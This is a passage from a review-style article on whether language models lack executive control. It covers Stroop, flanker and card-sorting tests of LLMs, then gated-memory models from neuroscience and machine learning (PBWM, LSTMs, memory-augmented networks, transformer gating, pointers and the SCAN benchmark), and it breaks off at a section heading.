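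The models did far better when all the letters called for the same answer, but those strings don't require a model to find the middle. In an earlier version of the work, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), de Langis and colleagues acknowledged that the models might have trouble with the idea of a centre. If the outer letters had reliably determined the models' answers, scores on strings with conflicting letters should have been well below 50%. The result therefore fits losing track of the position at least as well as it fits failing to inhibit a response.

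The card sorting test had 102 cards, and the sorting rule changed every ten to fifteen. With a prompt close to the instructions people receive, the six models got 12–32% right, compared with 77% for healthy adults. Guessing randomly among the four options would get 25% right.

De Langis and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers thought this text might act as a kind of executive. It greatly improved performance on the flanker task. A reasoning version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got 91% of the conflicting strings right, compared with 47% for the ordinary version, and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters rose from 64% to 98.5%. The models often wrote thousands of tokens for a problem that takes a person half a second. They wrote just as much when the letters did not conflict, so they don't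 seem to have adjusted the length of their reasoning to the need for control.

Reasoning helped much less on card sorting. The reasoning Llama scored 14–30%, depending on the prompt, and the ordinary Llama scored 28–33%. Qwen3-8B scored up to 53%, but it was compared with the older Qwen2-7B, so the gain may not come from reasoning. The written thoughts often exceeded a limit of 30,000 tokens, and some included cards that did not exist. In their published abstract, de Langis and colleagues still express hope that future reasoning models could make up for these weaknesses.

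### Card sorting at the human level

Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave a 64-card version of the test to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and thirty healthy people aged 20 to 35. The rule changed after ten correct cards in a row. The models saw the cards either as images or as written descriptions, and either answered directly or first reasoned step by step. Each model took the test ten times in each of these four conditions.

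The table shows how many rules the models completed, as a share of the five completed by a perfect performer. People averaged 0.95.

| Condition | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, direct answer | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Text, direct answer | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Image, step by step | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Text, step by step | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Step-by-step reasoning also reduced perseveration, which means continuing to follow an old rule after it has changed. With text input, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made an average of 15.9 such errors when it answered directly and 6.3 when it reasoned first.

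The card sorting test is decades old, so the models' training data surely included descriptions of it. Hao and colleagues therefore created a version about alien planetary systems, in which orbits, atmospheres and numbers of moons replaced shapes, colours and numbers of symbols. The results were much the same, which shows that the models did not depend on the familiar cards, although they could still have recognised a puzzle with three hidden rules.

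In a further experiment, the models role-played patients with impaired flexibility. Their mistakes resembled those of real patients, and Hao and colleagues suggest that the models may have a brain-like architecture for switching rules. This suggestion goes too far, because the training data contains many descriptions of how such patients behave, and a model can imitate that behaviour without sharing the mechanism behind it.

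### Why the card sorting results conflict

The two studies' results mostly agree when the test conditions match. When GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had to answer directly, they completed at most slightly more than a tenth of the rules, consistent with the poor scores in de Langis and colleagues' study. Both studies suggest that models from 2024 could not reliably sort cards without writing out their reasoning first.

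Results still differ on what reasoning adds, probably because the models differ in size and quality. The reasoning models in the card test of de Langis and colleagues had only 8 billion parameters and often failed to finish their reasoning. A larger, more recent comparison supports this explanation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which could reason for up to 4,000 tokens per card. When the cards were presented as text, the best models matched or exceeded the human range, and the models did better on card sorting than on the study's other two tests. The human range is rough because it comes from only eleven people. In an earlier study, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), all the models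 except DeepSeek also needed fewer rounds than people to complete the first rule.

One version of the prompt used by de Langis and colleagues told the models to keep the same rule after "correct" and try a different one after "incorrect". A model that followed this strategy exactly would make about two errors after each rule change, one on the first card and an average of one more while it looked for the new rule. With a change every ten to fifteen cards, it would get at least 80% right. The best score with this prompt was 53%, from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. The models therefore had trouble applying a strategy even when they were given one, so working one out was not the main obstacle.

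The answer format may have contributed. In some prompts, the model had to answer with only the number of its chosen option, so to follow the strategy it had to work out which rule its last answer had followed, pick a different rule and find the matching card without writing down any of these steps.

At least one prompt, as printed in the appendix, also contains a mistake. Its example of sorting by number matches two yellow triangles with four green triangles, which is sorting by shape. This could have misled the models, but it can't be the main cause of their low scores, because they also did poorly with the more human-like prompt, whose example is correct.

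It is also unclear what kind of errors the models made. The same six models followed the old rule on 31–50% of the cards in the 2025 version of the study, but on only 2–9% in the 2026 version. Guessing alone would match the old rule on about a fifth of the cards, so the later version probably counts such errors more narrowly. The kind of error matters for the comparison with patients because Milner's frontal patients could usually find the first rule and then got stuck on it. A model that never finds a rule has a different problem, even if its score is just as low.

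### Images, long answers and wording

Haznitrama and colleagues distinguish grounding failures, in which the model misreads the material or the instructions, from cognitive failures, in which it understands both but lacks the ability that the test measures. Only a cognitive failure could be evidence of missing executive control.

Images cause many failures of the first kind. In another test by Haznitrama and colleagues, the model has to search a set of boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes it has already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw the boxes only as an image and 0.99 when the image came with a written description, although the description added no new information. The researchers interpret this gap as difficulty in working with information that the model already has, but GPT-5 could equally have failed to extract the information from the image properly.

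However, images do not fully explain the Stroop results. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models a Stroop test entirely in text, with a written colour label in place of the ink. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% on matching items to 55.5% on conflicting ones, while people's accuracy in the original colour version fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. On conflicting items, the models answered with the word instead of the colour label 38% of the time, and people made the equivalent error 4% of the time. The models gave one answer at a time, so long lists of answers cannot explain the drop either.

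In the text version of the Stroop test, the word and the colour label are both text, so reading is no longer the more practised response. A model could fail by picking the wrong one of the two labels, with no strong habit to overcome. The result shows that irrelevant words interfere with these models, but it is less clear that the interference has the same cause as in people.

Tests with images also suggest that reading does not always dominate. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) compared 43 models on reading the word and naming the colour. Conflict between word and colour lowered accuracy, but 37 models were about equally good at both tasks, and only four strongly favoured reading. This is consistent with the good scores on short lists in Patel and colleagues' study, but it leaves unexplained why longer lists are so much harder.

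One mistake may lead to more, because once a model has written a word in place of its colour, that answer stays in the context and may make the same mistake more likely on the next item. X strings can't trigger this, because they contain no colour word to read. In mixed lists, answers to matching items also fit both instructions, so the model's earlier answers are weaker evidence that the task is to name colours. An experimenter could test this explanation by showing the same forty words one at a time, each in a fresh conversation. If accuracy stayed high, the model would still have a problem keeping to its goal through a long answer, but repeating the instruction every few words might fix it.

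The wording of the instruction also affects performance. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) asked models "What color is the word in this image?", which can refer to the ink or to the meaning of the word. When the two conflicted, most models did badly and often gave the written colour. Telling them to ignore the word lowered accuracy further, possibly because mentioning the word drew more attention to it. *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) put the question inside the image and found that models still had trouble with the conflict. It argues that better scores on ordinary colour tests may not show real control over interference.

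### Whether reasoning and tools count

Patel considers written reasoning and code ways of avoiding the Stroop test. He told Dolan that people can cheat too, for example by blurring their vision so they can't read the words, which would invalidate their result. De Langis and colleagues gave a similar reason for barring step-by-step answers in their 2025 version. The human experiments demand fast responses, which leaves people little chance to deliberate.

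The objection is convincing for code. A program that measures the colour of each pixel doesn't read the word, so the word can't conflict with the colour. The objection is much less convincing for written reasoning in card sorting. The standard test has no time limit, and people are free to tell themselves "colour was wrong, so try shape". Holding the current rule in mind is part of what the test measures, and a model that writes the rule down and then follows it does something similar, using text as its working memory. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton also described taking deliberate steps as the ability that deep learning lacked.

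Whether a test should allow reasoning depends on what it is meant to measure. Reasoning has to be off to test whether a network can override a habit within the computation for a single token, but it should be on to test whether the whole system can hold a goal and change it. The poor scores for direct answers settle only the first question. Hao and colleagues' results show that a prompt asking for steps was enough to change the answer to the second, without any new part in the network.

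Patel expects that more training data would let models handle longer lists, which weakens the case for a new component. "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task," he told Dolan. He would regard such an improvement as control learned for one task through exposure, not as general control. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes his claim harder to test, because a model that passed the Stroop test would also have to pass new conflict tasks that its developers could not have trained it on.

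### What human tests show about a model

All the models in the three main studies (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2) now have successors, as do GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from the follow-up Stroop test. Haznitrama and colleagues' study comes closest to a current retest of card sorting, but it predates the leading models of late 2026. The latest of these results for forty-word Stroop lists come from the September 2025 test.

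An older model's failures on tests of executive function are a poor guide to how newer models will perform. *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools* gave models Italian tests of prefrontal function, including one that involves estimating quantities people know only roughly. GPT-3.5 struggled to give sensible estimates, but GPT-4 scored in the normal range. The review *Language models and psychological sciences* similarly found that models were failing fewer and fewer "frontal" tests. Some of this progress may come from training data that describes the tests. But a failure that disappears in the next version of a model was probably not caused by a fixed limit of the transformer design.

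Passing a test of executive function, or making humanlike errors on it, doesn't show that a model does the task the way people do. Hou and colleagues found that models, like people, make more errors on the n-back test when a letter matches one at a nearby position but not the one at the right position. But the models also wrongly said "match" to ordinary letters 33% of the time, compared with 7% for people.

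Hou and colleagues also tested whether the usual psychological categories apply to language models. They sorted thirteen tests into five groups, such as working memory and cognitive control, and asked whether a model's scores on some tests in a group helped to predict its scores on the others. These groups did not predict scores reliably better than random ones. In people, lesion and behavioural studies give some reason to expect that a low score on one executive test helps predict scores on others. That expectation is unsafe for language models. GPT-4o, for example, could sort cards almost perfectly with step-by-step reasoning but got only 15% of the colours right on a long Stroop list.

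## Gated working memory and task signals

Researchers built computer models of how people do the Stroop and card sorting tests long before anyone proposed a prefrontal component for deep learning. In these models, a task signal biases the competition between responses, and a gate controls what working memory keeps.

### The Stroop network

Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland published the classic network model of the Stroop test in 1990. In it, the pathway from the written word to the answer is stronger than the one from the ink colour.

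A small calculation shows what a task signal adds. Suppose the word GREEN appears in red ink. The word pathway supports the answer "green" with a strength of 2, and the colour pathway supports "red" with a strength of 1. A softmax turns these strengths into probabilities:

P(red) = e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39) ≈ 0.27

Without help, the network names the ink correctly only about a quarter of the time. Now add a signal for "name the ink" that multiplies the word pathway by 0.2, which lowers its strength from 2 to 0.4:

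P(red) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰·⁴) = 2.72 / (2.72 + 1.49) ≈ 0.65

The correct answer is now the more likely one, although no weight has changed. Without the signal, the network goes back to reading.

The signal could instead support the colour pathway. Adding 1.6 to that pathway's strength gives 2.6 against the word pathway's 2, and the probability of "red" is again 0.65, because a softmax depends only on the difference between the strengths. This fits Miller and Cohen's account of inhibition. A signal of fixed size can be too weak to overcome a stronger habit. If more practice raised the word pathway to 5, multiplying it by 0.2 would leave both pathways at 1, and the network would be right only half the time.

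In early models of this kind, the modellers put the task signal in by hand. The models did not explain how a network could learn which signals it needs, or how it could keep the right one active and replace it at the right moment.

### Holding and updating a memory

Neurons in the prefrontal cortex can keep a pattern of activity going by exciting one another, but the pattern also has to change when the goal does. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, in *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory*, describe gating as a way to switch between holding and updating. In its simplest form, a gated memory follows this rule:

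mₜ = gₜ·xₜ + (1 − gₜ)·mₜ₋₁

Here m is the content of the memory, x is the new input, and g is the gate, a number between 0 and 1. When g is 1, the input replaces the old content, and when g is 0, the memory stays as it was. Values in between mix the two, so the gate has to close almost completely to protect a memory for long. If g stays at 0.1, about 35% of the original content is left after ten steps (0.9¹⁰), compared with about 90% if g stays at 0.01.

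A memory may also need a gate on its output. In a common experiment, a monkey stares at a cross while a light flashes to one side. The monkey has to wait until the cross disappears before looking towards where the light was. Neurons must hold the location throughout the delay without moving the eyes early.

One gate for the whole memory is often not enough. In the 1-2-AX test, digits and letters appear one at a time. The target is an A followed by an X if the latest digit was a 1, and a B followed by a Y if it was a 2. A person has to remember the latest digit while replacing the letters. Some early theories proposed that dopamine opens the gate, but dopamine reaches most of the prefrontal cortex at once, so it would tend to update the digit and the letter together. Miller and Cohen's chess player likewise has to change the next move while keeping the strategy.

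### How PBWM learns to open its gates

O'Reilly and Frank proposed a solution in *Making working memory work* (2006). Their model, PBWM (prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia working memory), divides the prefrontal layer into groups of neurons called stripes, each with its own gate. The basal ganglia operate the gates. They are well suited to this because they form many parallel loops with the frontal cortex, and one loop can be active while its neighbours are inactive.

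Normally the basal ganglia inhibit each loop. Go and NoGo neurons compete over each stripe. If the Go neurons win, they release the loop and the stripe takes in the current input. The gate then closes, and the stripe's neurons maintain the new pattern by exciting one another. In the 1-2-AX task, one stripe can hold the digit while another takes in each new letter.

The model learns from reward when to open each gate. At first it opens them roughly at random. If a stripe happens to store the 1, and some letters later the model responds correctly and receives more reward than predicted, a burst of dopamine strengthens the Go connections involved. This makes the model more likely to store a digit next time. If the reward is smaller than predicted, dopamine dips and the NoGo connections grow stronger. Since the reward may come long after the gate opened, the model also learns which states predict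 reward, so a useful decision can trigger dopamine before the reward arrives.

*Making working memory work* criticizes accounts of executive function for often amounting to a homunculus, a little person inside the head who makes the decisions. PBWM replaces the homunculus with many small decisions about whether to open a gate, each learned from its consequences. The modellers still chose the stripes and loops, but the model learns the policy for using them.

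Hazy and colleagues list the tasks that PBWM and related models can simulate, including card sorting, the Stroop test and the n-back test. A later gating model, from Soni and Frank's *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, also learns from reward how to store items, and so makes better use of a small memory. These simulations show that gating can reproduce human behaviour, but not whether a network with gates handles unfamiliar problems better than one without them.

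### The gates of an LSTM

Engineers had their own version of gating before PBWM. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in 1997, and its usual modern form is:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ
hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The memory c is a list of numbers, c̃ is the proposed new content, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The input gate i controls what enters, the forget gate f controls what stays, and the output gate o controls what the rest of the network sees. If f equals 1 − i, the first line is the gating rule given earlier. The network calculates each gate from the current input x and its own previous output h, for example:

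iₜ = σ(Wᵢxₜ + Uᵢhₜ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

The gates also make the network easier to train. For the network to learn that an early input mattered, backpropagation has to carry an error signal back through every step in between. If each step halves the signal, about a millionth of it is left after twenty steps. When the forget gate is close to 1, the signal passes through the memory almost unchanged.

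LSTMs differ from PBWM most in how they learn. Backpropagation calculates how much every gate at every past step contributed to the error. PBWM trains its gates using only a signal that things went better or worse than expected, which is more plausible for a brain but makes learning harder. An LSTM also usually has a separate set of gates for each memory cell, whereas one gate in PBWM controls a whole stripe. In a standard LSTM, the gates and the content draw on the same inputs, but PBWM can send different signals to each, so a gate could learn to open for any digit, regardless of which one it is.

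Buonomano's doubt that LSTM gates have a close biological counterpart is therefore reasonable if it concerns single cells. The gates more closely resemble whole loops between the basal ganglia and the cortex. The LSTM is hard to use as evidence on whether networks need a dedicated executive part, because its gates do part of the prefrontal cortex's job but are spread throughout the network.

### Rules learned with a gate

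The clearest early evidence that a gated memory can improve generalisation comes from *Prefrontal Cortex and Flexible Cognitive Control* (Rougier, Noelle and colleagues, 2005). Its network learned four tasks involving objects that varied along five dimensions, such as colour, size and shape, with four possible values on each. The tasks were naming a feature, deciding whether two objects matched, picking the smaller of two values and picking the larger. Only one dimension mattered at a time. When it was shape, the correct name for a large blue circle was "circle". The relevant dimension changed every 200 trials, and in part of the training the network had to discover it by trial and error.

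The network had a prefrontal layer of 30 units with a single gate. An unexpected reward stabilised the layer's activity, while the absence of an expected reward destabilised it so that another pattern could take over. PBWM was designed to improve on this all-or-nothing kind of gating, but a single gate was sufficient here because the network had only one rule to hold at a time.

Rougier and colleagues then tested the network on objects it had not been trained on in the current task. For example, it might have been trained to compare triangles but not to name them. Training covered 324 of the 1,024 possible objects. The full network got about 85% of the new objects right. Six other networks, with the same number of units and the same amount of training, made roughly three times as many errors, or about 55% correct. One of the six was a proper ablation, differing from the full network only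 in lacking the gate.

Training on a variety of tasks mattered at least as much as the gate. When the full network learned two tasks instead of four, with the same number of trials, it made more than four times as many errors on new objects. It got fewer than 40% right and did worse than the networks that lacked its prefrontal mechanisms but had trained on all four tasks.

Rougier and colleagues attribute the gate's benefit to what the prefrontal units came to represent. During a block of trials in which shape mattered, the gate held one pattern of activity steady while the objects changed between circles, squares and triangles. The active units therefore formed connections to all the shapes and came to represent shape in general. After an error, the gate suppressed whichever units were active. A unit that represented both shape and colour was often suppressed because one of the two was wrong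 for the task, so units that represented a single dimension came to dominate. Networks without a gate tended to activate a new pattern for each object and memorise particular combinations of features.

The more a network's units resembled rules in this sense, the better it generalised. The correlation was 0.97, but it comes from only four network configurations, so it is less convincing evidence than the ablation.

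The same network reproduced the effects of frontal damage. The researchers trained it on one dimension a quarter as often as on the others, to make that dimension as unpractised as colour naming. The network was then slow to name that dimension when another conflicted with it, and became even slower after they removed 30% of its prefrontal units. In a simulated card sorting test, removing prefrontal units increased perseveration much more than other errors, as in Milner's patients. Unlike the 1990 Stroop network, this one had learned its task signals.

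The test was small. The networks had 145 internal units, the researchers ran each version ten times, and in every task only one dimension mattered. None of the six comparison networks was an LSTM, although LSTMs had existed for eight years. Each network's score was the best it reached in tests repeated throughout training, which inflates all the scores. Rougier and colleagues expect such clear-cut rules to help less with problems like recognising faces, where the categories are a matter of degree.

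### A task signal that prevents forgetting

A task signal may also protect what a network has already learned. Training a network on a second task often destroys its ability to do the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. People forget much less in this situation, and they sometimes learn better when they study one topic at a time.

In *A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control*, Russin, Zolfaghar and colleagues (2022) studied this with 16 faces arranged in a hidden four-by-four grid. A face's row and column gave the person's rank in popularity and competence. The network received two faces and a cue naming one of these qualities, and had to pick the person who ranked higher. It was trained on pairs one rank apart and then tested on pairs further apart.

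An ordinary network with 128 hidden units reached 100% on the test when the two kinds of question came in random order. When it learned all the popularity questions first and then all the competence questions, it gradually lost the first set. Russin and colleagues then added a control signal c that multiplied the activity h of the hidden units:

g = c ⊙ h

For popularity questions, c was 1 for half of the units and 0 for the other half, and for competence questions the values were swapped. With this signal, the network kept what it had learned in the first block while it learned the second.

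A unit multiplied by zero has no effect on the answer, so changing the weights into or out of it would not change the loss. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, and gradient descent does not change them. Only the parts that both tasks share, such as the network's representation of each face, can still change.

The ordinary network had also received the cue, so it did not fail for lack of information about the task. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2022) reports a similar failure on a different pair of tasks. After learning them one after the other, a standard network treated the first task as if it were the second and ignored the input that told them apart. When the two tasks were mixed together, the same kind of network learned to use that input. An ordinary network can therefore learn to use a task signal on its own if the tasks are mixed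 during training, and developers usually shuffle their data.

Russin and colleagues also wanted to explain why people sometimes do better with one topic at a time. They made the control signal s linger from one trial to the next:

sₜ = σ(cₜ + σ(sₜ₋₁ − 1 + λ))

In this equation, σ keeps values between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much of the signal carries over. With λ at 0.9, the network's performance fell on mixed questions but hardly changed on blocked ones. After a switch, the half of the network that should be off still has a signal of 0.9 on the next trial, 0.8 on the one after, and so on, so frequent switches leave both halves on much of the time.

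Reducing the strength of the control signal from 1 to 0.1 removed the problem. The paper interprets this as a trade-off between strong control and easy switching, but in this model the result follows almost directly from the equation. With a signal of 0.1, the amount carried over to the next trial is 0.1 − 1 + 0.9 = 0. It is unclear whether a more realistic system would show the same trade-off.

The researchers ran each version five times. They set the control signal by hand and did not test whether a network could discover how to divide its units. Their result also concerns retention more than generalisation, since the ordinary network judged the new pairs perfectly when its training was mixed.

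### A controller with an external memory

An LSTM's memory is a fixed set of cells, so a longer problem has to fit into the same space. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka removed this limit in 2014 with the Neural Turing Machine, which connects a controller network to a separate table of memory slots. The controller has to learn what to write, where to write it and when to read it back.

To keep the system trainable by gradient descent, the controller reads from all the slots at once, with a weight wᵢ for each:

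r = Σ wᵢMᵢ

If three slots contain 5, 8 and 2 and the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the controller reads 7.1, which is mostly the second slot. It can choose the weights by content, looking for slots that resemble a given pattern, or by position, moving to the next slot along. It writes in a similar way:

Mᵢ ← Mᵢ(1 − wᵢe) + wᵢa

Here e sets how much to erase, and a is the new content. When e is 1, this is the gating rule with a separate gate wᵢ for each slot. The Differentiable Neural Computer, which Graves and colleagues published in 2016, added a record of which slots are free and of the order in which the controller wrote to the slots, so it can find unused space and replay a stored sequence.

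Later researchers often used simpler memories, such as the stack, in which only the top item is accessible. A network can reverse a word by pushing its letters onto a stack one by one and then taking them off. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*, built three recurrent networks with stack-like memories. The networks learned to recognise correctly nested brackets of up to six types, which is hard without a stack because each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open.

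Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, made a much larger comparison, training 20,910 models on 15 tasks. The hierarchy in the title ranks problems by the memory a machine needs to solve them. Some need only a fixed number of internal states, some need a stack, and harder ones need a tape that the machine can read and write anywhere. The researchers tested a plain recurrent network on its own and as the controller of a stack or a tape, along with LSTMs and transformers. They trained every model on sequences of up to 40 symbols and then tested it on sequences of 41 to 500 to measure out-of-distribution generalisation directly.

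The table shows the percentage of correct output symbols on the longer sequences for seven of the tasks. Guessing would score 20% on bracketed arithmetic and bucket sort, and 50% on the other five.

| Task | Plain recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (odd or even number of ones) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reversing a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
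| Arithmetic with brackets | 41.3 | 59.2 | 32.5 | 96.1 | 95.4 |
| Duplicating a string | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Binary addition | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100.0 |
| Binary multiplication | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Bucket sort | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

Delétang and colleagues counted a task as solved if a network scored at least 90%. The network with a tape solved 11 of the 15 tasks, the one with a stack seven, the LSTM five, the plain recurrent network four and the transformer two. The LSTM's gates therefore added only one task to the plain network's total, a sorting task that a network can solve by counting, while a memory with addresses added far more.

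The researchers examined how some of the successful networks worked. In arithmetic with brackets, the controller had learned to set one goal aside while it finished a subgoal: it pushed its current result onto the stack when a bracket opened, worked out the part inside, and retrieved the earlier result when the bracket closed. On the parity task, which needs no extra memory, the controller made no real use of the stack.

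This is strong evidence that the right memory can help a network apply a procedure to much longer inputs. But the researchers supplied memories known to suit these problems, and a stack is close to a ready-made solution for reversing a string. The scores are also the best of ten runs, so they show that a network can learn the procedure but not that it usually does. On multiplication and square roots, even the network with a tape scored below 60%.

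The transformers' failures are harder to interpret. Delétang and colleagues suspect that much of the trouble came from how a transformer marks each token's position. A model trained on sequences of at most 40 symbols has no training on position 300, and none of the five marking schemes they tried solved this. A transformer with a good controller could fail for the same reason.

In the main tests, the models also could not read back their own output. Language models that reason in writing can, so their text may serve as a kind of tape. The paper's suggestion that more data and larger transformers might not overcome these limits therefore applies to transformers that must answer directly, and much less to models that can write out their work.

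### A prefrontal buffer in a small transformer

Jeong (2026), in *A Miniature Brain Transformer*, adds a prefrontal component to a transformer directly. The model has 3.7 million parameters and two external memory banks, one meant for remembering particular facts and the other for rules. Further modules bear the names of the thalamus, the amygdala, the prefrontal cortex and the cerebellum. The prefrontal module keeps a running average of what the model has recently retrieved:

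Fₜ = (1 − β)·Fₜ₋₁ + β·tanh(CₜW)

where C is the retrieved information and W a weight matrix. The average then biases the queries that the model uses to search its memory banks, which is a form of top-down modulation. The equation has the same shape as the gating rule, but β is a single learned number that stays the same for every input. The buffer therefore can't open for an important item and close for a distraction, which is the main point of a gate.

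Jeong trained seven versions of the model for 30 epochs (passes through the training data), starting from a plain transformer and adding modules step by step. One task was to memorise 32 pairs of symbols and then recall the partners of four symbols. The other was to continue a series of digits by adding 1 each time and returning to 0 after 9.

Without the prefrontal buffer, the model sent about 25% of its attention to the wrong memory bank. With the buffer, this share fell abruptly at the eleventh epoch and ended at 0.2%. Jeong concludes that the buffer is necessary for the two banks to specialise. The training objective explicitly rewarded the model for using the correct bank, so the buffer helped it meet a goal that Jeong had set.

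Specialisation did not make the model better at the tasks. Recall was 5.1% in the plain transformer, 5.0% just before Jeong added the buffer and 4.9% afterwards. Every version scored 100% on arithmetic. Recall was too hard for all the models and arithmetic too easy, so the experiment could hardly have revealed a benefit. Jeong attributes the poor recall to a lack of memory capacity. A fair test would use tasks of medium difficulty and include problems unlike those in the training data.

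### Gating that transformers learn on their own

A transformer may not need a built-in gate. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) trained very small transformers on a working memory task that requires selective gating. The models had no built-in working memory and only two layers, each with two attention heads. A head is one of the comparisons that a layer makes in parallel. The group included Michael Frank, who had developed PBWM with O'Reilly.

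The task has two registers, each holding one symbol. At every step, the model receives an instruction, a register and a new symbol, and must classify the new symbol as the same as or different from the one in that register. The new symbol then replaces the old one if the instruction is "store", but not if it is "ignore". For example, if register 1 holds symbol 3 and the model receives "ignore, register 1, symbol 4", the correct answer is "different" and register 1 still holds 3.

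One model got every answer right on 1,000 new sequences, whereas the best shortcut the researchers tried would get 80%. To find out how, they changed one part of the model's internal activity at a time and watched the effect on the answer.

The model's keys worked like input gates. In the second layer, steps marked "store" received 87% of the attention and steps marked "ignore" received 0.4%. When the researchers replaced a stored step's key with the key it would have had under "ignore", the model's attention moved away from that step in every case. The queries worked like output gates. Changing the register in the query made the model compare the new symbol with the content of the other register.

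The transformer's gating matches the brain's only in function. A closed gate in PBWM keeps an item out of memory, whereas the transformer keeps the ignored symbol in its context but gives it a key that later queries don't match. The transformer doesn't need to select what to store, because its context has room for every symbol.

Traylor and colleagues then trained 20 more models from different random starting points, each on 6 million examples. Five scored 100%, and the other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%. Three of the five perfect models quickly passed both tests for gating. Many of the others failed at least one test, some with scores as low as 49%, so they had probably found a different and less reliable method. Training alone can therefore produce gating, but not every time, even with millions of examples of a task that requires it.

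The new sequences were also of the same kind as the training sequences. Traylor and colleagues did not test the model with a third register or with symbols absent from its training. They point out that Liu and colleagues had trained similar transformers on a simpler task, with one register and two symbols, and found that the models did well on data like their training data but struggled with other data.

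## Keeping rules separate from content

A gate can hold a rule steady while the objects change, but the rule may still fail on objects that are new to the network. Some researchers therefore want the controller to handle only pointers to where each object is. A rule about pointers works for any object. For example, a rule that swaps two objects needs only their locations.

*How Limited Systematicity Emerges*, by O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues, describes the classical version of this idea, in which a mental process can work on the form of a thought while ignoring its content. Researchers disagree about whether a network must be designed with this separation or can learn it through training.

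### Pointers in the prefrontal cortex

Kriete, Noelle and colleagues (2013), in *Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia*, added pointers to PBWM, the gated model of working memory, a technique computer scientists call indirection. Suppose a network has to remember three-word sentences such as "Bob ate steak". If it stores the agent, the verb and the patient (the thing acted on) in separate groups of neurons, each group has to learn every word separately. If "girl" has never been the agent of a sentence, the agent neurons won't have learned it, even if the patient neurons have.

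In PBWM, a stripe is a group of neurons with its own gates. The network with pointers has two sets of stripes: filler stripes hold words, and role stripes hold the addresses of filler stripes. When "ate" arrives, the network might store it in filler stripe 2 and store the address "stripe 2" in the role stripe for verbs, which never has to represent "ate" itself. When the experimenters later ask for the verb, that address opens the output gate of filler stripe 2 and the word comes out.

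The researchers used ten words that could each fill any role, which made 1,000 possible sentences. They trained four networks on 200 of these sentences until each network got at least 95% right, then gave the networks three tests. The first used new sentences made of words in familiar roles. The second combined words that had never shared a sentence in training, such as "knife" and "tire". The third used two words as the patient for the first time.

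| Network | New sentences | New word pairs | Words in a new role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| PBWM without output gates | Good | Poor | Poor |
| PBWM with output gates | Good | Good | Poor |
| PBWM with output gates and pointers | Good | Good | Good |

Output gates helped with new pairs because they released one word at a time, so the other words in memory could not influence the answer. Pointers helped with new roles because the network had already stored the word in a filler stripe and used that stripe's address for other patients, so only the combination was new.

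Each version of PBWM adds one mechanism to the previous version, so the comparison isolates the effect of the pointers fairly well. The final version had nine more stripes than the others, but the researchers had chosen the number of stripes to suit the simplest version, so the extra size is unlikely to explain the result. They also helped the network by fixing the code for the addresses in advance and labelling every word with its role, so it didn't have to work out the grammar. The network also can't nest its pointers to arbitrary depth, which it would need to do to handle sentences inside sentences. Kriete and colleagues think limits like these may help to explain why people aren't perfectly systematic either.

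### The SCAN benchmark

In 2017, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced a larger test of systematicity called SCAN. A network reads a command and has to produce the matching sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice" should produce JUMP JUMP. A longer command might be "jump around right twice and walk thrice". A small grammar generates all the commands, so it is easy to leave chosen kinds of command out of the training data.

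Researchers call each way of dividing the data a split. The simple split is random, and in the length split the test answers are longer than any in training. The add-jump split was the hardest for networks of the time. Its training data contains "jump" only on its own, paired with JUMP, while "walk", "run" and "look" appear in all kinds of commands. The test commands combine "jump" with other words.

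The best network in Lake and Baroni's original paper got 1.2% of the add-jump test right. Bastings and colleagues later reached 12.5% with a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, combined with an attention mechanism. The same network scored 100% on the simple split, so it had learned the commands but could not apply them to a verb that appeared only in isolation during training.

### Syntactic attention

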